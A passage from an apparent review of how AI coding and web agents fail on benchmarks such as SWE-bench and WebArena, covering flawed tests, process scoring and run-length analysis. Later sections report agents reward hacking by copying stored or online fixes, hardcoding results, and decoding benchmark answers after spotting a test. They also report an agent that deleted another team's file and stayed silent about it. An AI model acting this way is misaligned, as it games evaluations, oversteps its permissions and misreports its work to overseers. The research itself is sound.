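| VisualWebArena (websites with image-based tasks) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Another five runs were too unclear to judge. In the broken AssistantBench tasks, agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. WorkArena's evaluator checks specific fields in the software's records, which may be why the reviewers found no mistakes there. But checking the final state isn't always enough, because OSWorld does this too and still rejected eight valid solutions.

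The figures for individual benchmarks are very uncertain. WebArena's is based on only 23 runs, so the true rate could be between about 10% and 42%. The labellers also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Of the 104 runs that all four reviewed, one labeller judged 7.7% to be mistaken failures and another judged 20.2% to be.

These mistakes can be harder to find in traces without screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots and had the two models relabel the runs, one model found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Researchers who read only text logs will therefore probably blame the agent too often.

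### Repairs to WebArena

Several teams have reviewed WebArena's tasks to correct them. *WebChoreArena* examined 229 tasks and found faults in 134: 75 had annotation errors, such as ambiguous task descriptions, and 59 had evaluation problems. It concluded that scores would stall at around 80%. *Surfer 2* corrected wrong labels on 71 tasks, close to the 75 annotation errors in *WebChoreArena*, though the tasks may not be the same. *WebNavigator* attributed 19.8% of its agent's failures to annotation errors or site problems.

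The most thorough repair is *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025), which audited all 812 tasks. It clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected evaluations that didn't match the task and changed how the evaluator compares answers. For the one agent tested, these repairs reduced false negatives (correct runs recorded as failures) by about 11%.

ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation illustrates the new check with a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent must return its answer in a fixed structure, with separate fields for the month and the count. The evaluator converts the agent's answer and the expected answer to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan", "January" and "january" count as the same month.

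The agent also has to state whether it was retrieving information, changing something or opening a page. This prevents some undeserved passes that the original evaluator could give, such as to an agent that opened the right page but never returned the requested data.

To score changes to a site, the evaluator reads a log of the browser's network traffic. Researchers can store this log and use it to rescore an old run after someone corrects a check, without rerunning the agent. Such logs would be a useful addition to any published set of traces.

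### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

Many tasks with unfair tests got through the screening that produced SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required specific implementation details, as in pylint-4551. In 26, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't describe, as in sympy-18199. The remaining seven had other problems.

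The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which had given o3 trouble. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also judged tasks rather than individual runs, so the audit doesn't show how often an agent failed a flawed task because of its own mistake.

OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Later scores show that most of them were not impossible. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, yet Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. It failed only about 23 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the flawed ones.

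A model might pass such a task by following the project's naming habits and guessing what the tests require, or by reproducing the developers' fix from its training data. OpenAI found signs of memorization in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and then added it. A failure on such a task may show only that the model hadn't memorized a detail.

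Other recorded failures come from faults in the software that runs the tests. Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Final Code*, studied eight leading agents from January 2025 and found three SWE-bench tasks on which all eight were marked as failing for reasons unrelated to their patches. In astropy-7606, every agent passed all the tests, but the benchmark recorded a failure. In astropy-8707 and astropy-8872, the tests failed while being set up or collected. The benchmark's maintainers confirmed all three bugs and had fixed the first by the time the paper was submitted.

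The researchers found these bugs by reading the test logs of 56 failed runs that contained no ordinary Python error. In 18 of the runs, the test environment had failed to start, and in 10 the agent had passed every test. The three buggy tasks account for 24 of these 28 runs.

The 28 runs are only 1.5% of the eight agents' 1,832 failures. This is a minimum, because Chen, Ma and Jiang manually checked only runs without an explicit error. A good fix for pylint-4551 would produce an import error, so their method would have counted it as the agent's own failure.

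### SWE-bench Pro and simulated users

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each one in its own code environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In a parallel review, five software engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter did not flag.

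Some of these faults help agents. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. This may partly explain the rise in the top score from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark, so a broken task isn't always one that agents wrongly fail.

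Newer benchmarks can add faults of their own. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) adapts 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks, including 25 from SWE-bench Pro. Most of the instructions are hidden from the agent and given to a second LLM, which plays the user and reveals the requirements over several messages. The best models solved about half of the tasks with full instructions and about a quarter in this conversational form.

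GPT 5.5 labelled 287 failed runs, and a run could have several labels. About 12% of the labels were for a requirement the simulated user never revealed. The researchers call these likely false negatives, since an agent can't meet a requirement it hasn't seen. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, so most of the labels were for the agent's own errors.

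Even a requirement the simulated user never states isn't always the user's fault. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could mention anything else. An agent that continued the conversation would have received the remaining requirements. To attribute these failures, someone would have to check whether the user had stopped giving requirements or the agent had submitted too early.

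The model that simulates the user may also affect the results. Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% of the tasks when GPT 5.5 played the user and 22.7% when Opus 4.7 did. The difference is only six tasks, so it could be chance, but Raghavendra and colleagues also found that GPT 5.5 followed its instructions better and inspected the agent's work more often.

### Faulty tests and the twelve unsolved tasks

The twelve small SWE-bench tasks that all 19 configurations failed are an obvious place to look for faulty tests. Mehtiyev and Assunção blame the agents' reasoning for most of these failures, but they did not check whether the tests were fair.

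None of the twelve tasks, which come from Django, SymPy and Matplotlib, is among the flawed tasks that other researchers have named. Chen, Ma and Jiang name three, all from Astropy. OpenAI's post on SWE-bench Verified names three others but doesn't list the remaining 79, so any number of the twelve, from none to all, could be among those 79.

Tasks that 19 configurations failed were probably hard for o3 too, so most of the twelve were likely in the audit. If they were typical of the audited tasks, roughly seven would have serious flaws, but they may well not be typical, since their fixes are unusually small.

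Individual tasks support different conclusions. On matplotlib-23476, the agent tried to remove correct behaviour, which looks like a real mistake. On django-10999, the agent followed the fix suggested in the bug report, while the developers had redesigned the code. Liu and colleagues would label this as an agent copying a flawed suggestion. OpenAI's reviewers might call it a misleading prompt, one of the four main faults they identified in SWE-bench Pro. The two labels describe the same behaviour but differ on whether a competent developer should have seen that the suggestion was wrong.

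Later overall scores don't settle the matter either. If results for individual tasks showed that newer models solve the twelve tasks, that would show the tests can be passed, but not whether those models understood the bugs better or remembered the developers' fixes.

### How much of the failure rate flawed tests can explain

The 82 flawed tasks set a rough upper limit on how many SWE-bench failures could be due to unfair tests. The limit assumes that an agent fails every flawed task and that OpenAI found all of them. The second assumption is fairly safe for serious flaws, because o3 consistently solved the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit.

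| Model and framework | Score | Failed tasks | Most that the flawed tasks could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SWE-agent | 15.1% | about 425 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands | 53.0% | 235 | 35% |
| GPT-5, SWE-agent | 66.0% | 170 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonar | 79.2% | 104 | 79% |
| Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 23 | 100% |

The true shares must be lower for most of these agents, since they pass some flawed tasks and fail others through their own mistakes. But the shares rise as agents improve, because the agents make fewer mistakes of their own while unfair tests remain until someone repairs them. Failures of older models are therefore mostly real, but those of the newest models need checking before anyone uses them as evidence of a weakness.

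This also weakens the view that coding agents find the right code and then write a bad fix. In the three-stage analysis of SWE-bench runs, a correct fix that an unfair test rejects looks the same as a bad edit in the right place. GPT-5 had roughly 116 such "edit quality" failures in SWE-agent, and up to 82 of them could have been on flawed tasks. The actual number is probably well below 82, but the published data don't show what it is.

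The reply that most failures are real has better support on web benchmarks, because people examined the runs. Dong and colleagues confirmed that the agent was at fault in 122 of the 150 failures they studied, and many of these were clear failures. In 36 of them, the main problem was that the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked a button labelled "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results", and no change to the evaluator would make that run a success.

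A similar review of failed patches would give a much better estimate for SWE-bench. Developers could read each patch alongside the issue text, without seeing the tests, and judge whether it fixes the problem described. Researchers could also add missing details, such as the name `get_annotation`, to the flawed tasks and rerun the same agents several times. Failures that disappeared would have been due to the task description, and any that remained would be much stronger evidence about the agent.

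## Poor process and shortcuts in runs that pass

A run can pass its tests even though the agent worked badly or copied a stored solution. Researchers who read only failed runs miss these problems. Without passing runs for comparison, they may also blame failures on a habit that is just as common in successful runs. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENTLENS* that agents blindly repeated much the same action in 44.9% of failed runs and 46.0% of passing runs.

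### How AgentLens scores a run

AgentLens is a program that uses fixed rules, not an LLM, to score how an agent worked. Sahoo and colleagues applied it to OpenHands runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified. They kept only tasks with at least five passing runs, which they needed to judge the other runs against. This left 47 tasks and 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

The program first labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and planning). The label depends on what the agent has already done, so reading a file is normally exploration, but rereading a file the agent has edited is verification. To check the labels, five software engineers and two LLMs labelled 200 actions, and they agreed closely (a multi-rater kappa of 0.933). The program's labels matched their consensus 93.8% of the time.

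It then merges five passing runs of the same task into one graph. Steps that do the same thing, such as two searches for similar words or two edits to the same function, become a single point. The graph branches where the runs differ. The graph used to score a run never includes that run.

Suppose a function called `parse_date` misreads dates, and two runs have fixed it:

- **Run A** searches for `parse_date`, reads `dates.py`, edits `parse_date` and runs the tests.
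- **Run B** searches for `parse_date`, reads `dates.py`, edits a helper function called `split_date` and runs the tests.

The merged graph begins with the two shared steps and then splits into two branches, each with an edit and a test run. Now two more runs pass:

- **Run C** reads an unrelated file, edits `parse_date`, repeats the same edit three times and stops.
- **Run D** reads `forms.py`, which calls the function, fixes the problem there and runs the tests.

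A quarter of the score is for coherence, which rewards moving forward through the stages:

coherence = F / (F + B) × (1 − r / T)

F is the number of moves forward, such as from exploration to implementation, and B the number of moves back. T is the number of moves between consecutive steps, including those that stay in the same stage, and r is the number of blind retries. Run C has one move forward, none back and three retries in four moves, so its coherence is 1 × (1 − 3/4) = 0.25. Run D makes two moves forward and scores 1.

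The other parts compare the run with the graph. The table puts everything on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Part of the score | Weight | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of the steps on the closest path that the run matches | 0.25 | 25 | 25 |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 25 | 100 |
| Stages of the reference that the run matches at least once | 0.18 | 33 | 33 |
| Stages in the same order as in the reference | 0.12 | 40 | 75 |
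| Matching steps in the right order, with few extra steps | 0.10 | 22 | 29 |
| Outcome: 100 for a pass, 0 for a failure | 0.10 | 100 | 100 |
| **Total** | | **35.5** | **59.1** |

Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run "Ideal" if it scores at least 70, "Solid" if it scores from 47 to just under 70, and "Lucky" if it scores below 47. Run C is therefore Lucky. Run D matches the reference no better than Run C, but its orderly process makes it Solid.

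### Lucky passes by model

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 were Ideal (20.2%), 785 Solid (69.1%) and 122 Lucky (10.7%). The Lucky share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. In the table, quality is the average score of each model's passing runs, and ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Lucky share of passes | Pass rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) |
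| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) |

Every model ranks differently on the two measures, although some of the differences are trivial. The top two swap places, but they are only about one point apart on each measure. The most surprising change is GPT-4o's rise from last to third. The order of the models stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rise just because it solved only easy tasks. It still failed nearly two thirds of its runs, so the higher rank doesn't make it a better agent.

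### Five kinds of lucky pass

A fixed set of rules sorts the lucky passes into five groups.

| Group | Runs | Average steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | Makes a quick fix and stops without checking it |
| Brute force | 42 | 35.6 | Retries, goes in circles or undoes its own work until something passes |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | Makes what looks like a partial fix, which the tests accept |
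| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | Keeps looking around without a clear purpose |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 15.5 | Solves the task in a way that the reference runs did not |

Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal passes, and the two Codex models produced 26 of the 41 incomplete ones. All five cases of excessive exploration came from GPT-4.1. On django-11066, which needs a one-line fix, GPT-4.1 made the correct edit early and ran the relevant tests successfully at step 43. It then explored for another 57 steps, and the whole run used 2.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

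The "incomplete" group is the least convincing. A run is labeled incomplete when its edits cover little of what the reference runs changed, so a complete fix in an unusual place could get the same label. Sahoo and colleagues don't report testing whether these patches leave part of the bug unfixed.

One case also raises doubts about the benchmark. On requests-1724, a task from a Python library for web requests, GPT-5.3-Codex passed after six steps in which it wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library. GPT-4.1 passed after 34 steps, also without an edit that AgentLens could find. A run that changes nothing shouldn't pass tests that fail on the old code. Either the logs or labels missed an edit, or these tests can pass without a fix. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes, so the problem matters for the overall count.

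### How firm the 10.7% is

The cut-off of 47 is partly a convention. Sahoo and colleagues rounded it up from 46.4, the threshold that best separated passes from failures in a pilot with 278 other runs. The pilot used a different score, with other weights and no points for the outcome, while the score in the worked example adds ten points for passing. The paper doesn't report how the lucky share would change with a different cut-off.

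The share of lucky passes also depends on which runs are used as references. When the researchers rebuilt the graphs from randomly chosen passing runs by other models, the share was 8.3%. Removing lucky passes from those graphs raised it to 9.2%. The ranking of the models changed little in either test, so the differences between models are more reliable than the overall percentage.

An unusual but sound method can score low. On sphinx-10323, a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it and checked the fix in several ways. The run scored 37 and counted as lucky because it matched only 11% of the reference. Without the "divergent but valid" group, the lucky share falls from 10.7% to 9.4%. The "incomplete" group also depends on how closely the edits match the reference, and leaving it out too lowers the share to 5.8%. The remaining 66 runs are the best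 evidence of poor process, though a three-step fix for an easy bug may be efficient rather than careless.

### Whether lucky passes would happen again

If these passes were luck, the same model should often fail when it tries the task again. Sahoo and colleagues don't test this, but they do have indirect evidence against luck. Luck should play a larger part on tasks that agents usually fail, so passing runs on those tasks should be of lower quality. However, the share of failed runs on a task had no correlation with the quality of its passing runs (r = 0.00).

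On scikit-learn-12585, a task from a machine-learning library, Opus 4.6 had six lucky passes, and in each it made a quick fix without checking it. It averaged about five runs per task, so it probably passed this one nearly every time. Making a quick fix looks like a habit that works on this bug, so "unverified" would describe these passes better than "lucky".

Not checking results could still cause failures elsewhere. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This correlation may not mean that checking causes success, because an agent that is close to a solution has more to check.

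Researchers could answer the question more directly with the published AgentLens data. For each passing run, they could calculate how often the same model passed its other runs of that task, then compare lucky passes with Solid ones. With about five runs per model and task, the estimates for single tasks would be rough, but the average over 122 lucky passes should be informative.

### Agents that found the answers

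Some agents pass by finding an existing solution instead of working it out. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term that covers any way of getting a good score without doing the intended work. A process score such as AgentLens may not catch it, because an agent that copied a stored fix, edited the right function and ran the tests would look much like one that had solved the problem efficiently.

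Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks and looked for such behaviour in 1,634 runs from three of the benchmarks. They used Docent, a tool in which an LLM searches traces for behaviours that a user describes. On AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the live web, agents found the benchmark's own answers in eight cases, either on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or in a research paper. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

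The team checked a sample of the runs that Docent flagged, which catches false alarms but not cases the tool missed, so there may have been more than eight.

Kapoor and colleagues also found a leak caused by a framework rather than by the agents. The framework, used for the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench, included real benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt. They noticed this in the logs after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

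Stronger models can take more extreme shortcuts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web benchmark, then found the encoded answers online and decoded them.

### Fixes left in the repository

SWE-bench tasks come from real projects, so a copy of the project can already contain the fix. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) confirms that later versions of the code had not been properly removed from the official SWE-bench environments, so an agent could find the developers' fix by searching the project's stored history. SWE-bench has since released corrected environments. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that found the fix this way on a Django task, then copied the change into the function and checked the result.

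The public environments for SWE-bench Pro had the same problem. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured its effect by running models with and without the later history. Without that history, Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, Sonnet 4.6's fell by 3.66 points and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.32. Other models' scores changed little.

This comparison is better evidence than a count of suspicious commands, because an agent may look at the fix on a task it would have solved anyway. GPT-5.4 opened the commit containing the reference patch on 5.33% of tasks, more than the 3.32 points it lost. Opus 4.6 opened it on 4.67% but lost 6.87 points, so it probably also found fixes in other ways, unless part of the drop is due to chance.

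Later models exploited such openings far more often. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports reward hacking in 24% of Claude Opus 4.7's SWE-bench Pro runs and 73% of Fable 5's, with 49 runs in the comparison. The rates then dropped sharply with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, Fable 5's rate was only 1.5%. Access to stored history and the internet varied between tests, so these rates depend heavily on what the model could reach in each environment. Internet access matters in particular. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited traces of Opus 4.8 and reports that the model found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the project's history in 9%.

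### Attempts that cannot succeed

Removing the stored fixes protects the score, but agents may still look for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 tasks from large projects such as Linux, in an environment with no internet access and no trace of the fix. Nearly every model searched for a stored fix. They typically tried to solve the task first and searched only when they got stuck, mostly on the hardest tasks.

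Gui argues that models learned this during training in environments that leaked the answer. The MiMo report gives some support for this explanation. Its team warns that a model trained in the faulty SWE-bench environments tends to earn rewards by looking up later code. Gui's experiment doesn't test the explanation directly, and its tasks were chosen to be hard enough to provoke such attempts.

These searches also complicate studies of failed runs. An agent that spends its last 20 steps looking for a stored fix may appear to be exploring the code, so an annotator could record a search failure when the agent had stopped trying to work out a fix.

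It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. Gui treats routine browsing of a project's history and reproducing a fix from memory as honest, although a remembered fix inflates the score just as a copied one does. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt to cheat only if the agent's commands make that purpose clear. It doesn't require an admission in the written reasoning, because the amount of reasoning shown varies widely between models.

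*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this judgement by planting shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This method detects the planted shortcuts more reliably but can't measure how often agents find others.

### Current rates on Gray Swan's scenarios

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the most recent cheating rates. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

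| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan wrote the scenarios and keeps them private, so the rates can't be used to correct scores on SWE-bench or WebArena. Its definition of cheating is also broader than finding a stored answer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have passed that run.

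## Whether long runs and frequent errors are signs of failure

Failed runs are usually longer than successful ones and often contain more error messages. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that stopping runs early could save computation. But hard tasks also produce long runs and many errors, so a long run or frequent errors may show only that the task was hard. In several experiments that changed how an agent worked, the length of its runs changed a lot while its score changed little.

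### How much longer failed runs are

Majgaonkar and colleagues compared three frameworks on two versions of SWE-bench. They counted each thought, action and result separately, so one turn of the agent loop can add three to a trace's length.

| Framework | Benchmark | Average success | Average failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Lite | 61.0 | 79.9 | 31.0% |
| OpenHands | Verified | 54.1 | 98.6 | 82.5% |
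| SWE-agent | Lite | 158.4 | 178.3 | 12.6% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 152.0 | 180.1 | 18.5% |
| Prometheus | Lite | 87.2 | 136.5 | 56.6% |
| Prometheus | Verified | 146.6 | 220.9 | 50.7% |

Successful and failed runs overlap a lot in length, even though their averages differ. On Verified, SWE-agent's longest success (447) was longer than its longest failure (377), and OpenHands' longest success and failure were almost equal (295 and 297). A cut-off low enough to save much computation would therefore also end some runs that would have succeeded.

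### Which errors agents meet

Chen, Ma and Jiang counted the Python errors that eight agents encountered in 3,977 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Agents solved about the same share of tasks in runs with at least one error (54.6%) as in runs without any (54.4%). Success fell sharply only in runs with many errors.

| Errors in the run | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4% |
| 1–2 | 58.6% |
| 3–5 | 54.9% |
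| 6–10 | 52.1% |
| 11–15 | 37.2% |
| 16–20 | 28.0% |
| More than 20 | 22.6% |

The count includes errors that agents cause on purpose when they reproduce a reported bug, which may be why runs with one or two errors did slightly better than runs with none. The pattern also varies between agents. Blackbox AI did worse in runs with errors than in runs without them (61.5% against 72.5%), while MarsCode did better (55.8% against 45.6%). Ma and colleagues found the same kind of split across many more configurations.

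The most common error was ModuleNotFoundError, which means Python can't find a package or file the code tries to import. It appeared 1,053 times, on 267 of the 500 tasks. The next most common were TypeError (992 times), where code uses the wrong type of value, and AttributeError (841 times), where code tries to use an attribute or method that an object doesn't have. Database errors were also frequent.

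Chen, Ma and Jiang looked for the errors that were hardest to repair by checking how often the same message came back later in the same run. OSError, which covers problems with files and the operating system, recurred in 5 of 7 cases (71%). Django's IntegrityError, which means that a change would break a database rule, recurred in 15 of 26 (58%). IndentationError and SQLite's own IntegrityError each recurred in 9 of 18 (50%). ModuleNotFoundError, the most common error, was among the easiest to get past, recurring in only 110 of 785 cases (14%).

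The top of this ranking is based on very few cases. A repeated error message also doesn't always mean the agent is stuck on the error, because an agent that reruns a test script before finishing the fix will see the same message again.

The number of errors rises with the number of steps (r = 0.59), so a high count partly reflects a long run. Using an error rate instead partly corrects for this. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a command that ran the agent's own tests ended with an error code. Across six models, the average rate was 19.8% on solved tasks and 21.3% on unsolved ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

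### Why the result on length reverses

Mehtiyev and Assunção found the usual pattern in all 19 of their configurations. Across tasks, each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so task difficulty explains part of the difference in length.

When different agents attempted the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer. Across the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%), far more than chance would produce.

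An invented example shows how both results can hold. Two agents attempt two tasks ten times each. The number of steps depends only on the agent and the task, so an agent's failed attempts at a task take exactly as many steps as its successful ones.

| | Easy task | Hard task | Average success | Average failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong agent** | 40 steps, solves 9 of 10 | 60 steps, solves 5 of 10 | 47.1 steps | 56.7 steps |
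| **Weak agent** | 20 steps, solves 5 of 10 | 40 steps, solves 1 of 10 | 23.3 steps | 32.9 steps |
| **Average success** | 32.9 steps | 56.7 steps | | |
| **Average failure** | 23.3 steps | 47.1 steps | | |

The strong agent's successes, for instance, average (9 × 40 + 5 × 60) / 14 = 47.1 steps. Although length has no effect on success in this example, failures are longer on average in each agent's row, because most of an agent's failures come from the hard task. The pattern reverses in each task's column, because most of the successes on a task come from the strong agent, which takes more steps on everything.

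So the same-task result doesn't show that taking more steps helps. Comparing runs on the same task removes the effect of task difficulty but introduces differences between agents, and the stronger agents in this collection tended to work longer. Better agents don't always work longer, though. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that scored higher after further training while its median run fell from 150 to 98 steps on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

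A fair comparison of the lengths of passing and failed runs would use repeated runs of one configuration on one task. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes suitable data from eight runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Many tasks should have both passes and failures. If failed runs were still longer than passing runs on the same task, length would be a real warning sign for that configuration.

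Other supposed warning signs need the same care, since anything that builds up over a run will look like a predictor if long runs fail more often. *CatchBench* (2026) tests whether knowing how a run's steps depend on each other helps predict failure beyond what the run's size predicts. On the coding tasks of SWE-Gym, the apparent contribution of this information changed sign once the researchers allowed for a curved relationship between size and failure, but on TAU-bench the sign did not change.

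### What the stronger agents did differently

Mehtiyev and Assunção also examined which behaviours correlated with a high score across the 19 agents. They used a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if they are opposite. Higher-scoring agents tended to make their first edit later (ρ = +0.68), spend less of their first ten steps editing (ρ = −0.78) and spend more of the run on validation (ρ = +0.50). At the extremes, an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at about step 9 on average, while one with Claude 3 Opus began with an edit.

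The two results about editing are nearly the same result, because an agent that waits until step 9 to edit can't use many of its first ten steps for editing. Trae, a framework running the model Doubao, is an exception to the validation result. It solved 78% of the tasks and used 0.1% of its steps for validation.

These are correlations across 19 agents, so they don't show that making a weak agent read first would help. A weak model could read ten files and still misunderstand them. Claude Opus 4.5 is better than Claude 3 Opus in many ways, and its tendency to read first may result from its ability rather than cause its score.

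The agents also hardly adapted to the task. Of the six that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined more closely, Claude 3 Opus started editing at once whether the fix was large or small, and OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet always waited until about step 9.5. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag early edits and save computation on runs that are likely to fail. But if an agent starts the same way on every task, the flag mostly shows which agent is running, which the operator already knows. A useful monitor would have to distinguish between runs of the same agent.

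### Traces as graphs

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns each trace into a graph called a Graphectory. Each distinct action is a point, and arrows show the order in which the agent acted. If the agent repeats an action, the arrow returns to an existing point, so loops are easy to count. Other links connect a directory to its files and a file to its blocks of code, which shows how the agent moved around the project.

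The program also labels actions as localization (L), patching (P) or validation (V), partly according to what came before. Running a Python script counts as localization before the first edit and as validation afterwards. The sequence of labels summarizes the run, with subscripts counting consecutive actions of the same kind. SWE-agent solved django-10973 with both Devstral and DeepSeek-V3, but Devstral's run was L₅P₅LPV and DeepSeek-V3's was L₆P. Devstral edited, looked at the code again, edited once more and ran a test, while DeepSeek-V3 made one edit and submitted it without checking it.

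Liu, Chen and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs from four models in SWE-agent and OpenHands. Failed runs generally had larger graphs with more loops, but for Claude Sonnet 4 these measures mostly didn't distinguish failures from successes. Graphs also grew with the difficulty that human developers had assigned to the tasks, so task difficulty may explain the general pattern, as it may for length. Strong models can also produce large graphs. According to *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which presents a tool for browsing the graphs, the graphs of SWE-agent's runs average 46 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 15 with DeepSeek-V3.

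### Interrupting agents during a run

Liu, Chen and colleagues then built a monitor into SWE-agent that updates the graph as the agent works. It looks for loops, long periods in one phase and skipped phases, such as submitting a patch without testing it. When it finds one, it warns the agent, and for loops and skipped phases it also deletes the latest step. They tried it on 86 cases in which SWE-agent had shown such problems in at least two of three runs.

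| Model | Cases | Solved without the monitor | Solved with it | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| Devstral | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 | 39.6 |

The gains of 6.9 to 23.5 points amount to about ten more solved tasks, and the comparison is biased towards the monitor. Without it, a task counted as solved only if every repeated run that showed the problem ended in success. An agent with a 33% chance of success on every attempt would succeed twice in a row only 11% of the time. If a task needed only one success with the monitor, as seems likely, a rise like DeepSeek-R1's could appear even if the monitor had no effect.

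The drop in the number of steps is better evidence, especially for Devstral, though some of the drop may come from deleting steps. The experiment therefore provides fair evidence that warnings reduce wasted work, but only weak evidence that they lead to more fixes.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) reports a larger effect from a small trained model that checks each action before the agent takes it. The model can allow the action, redirect the agent or make it pause. With these checks, Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 30% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. Because the feedback depends on the situation, the result doesn't show which change in behaviour mattered.

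### Changing one behaviour at a time

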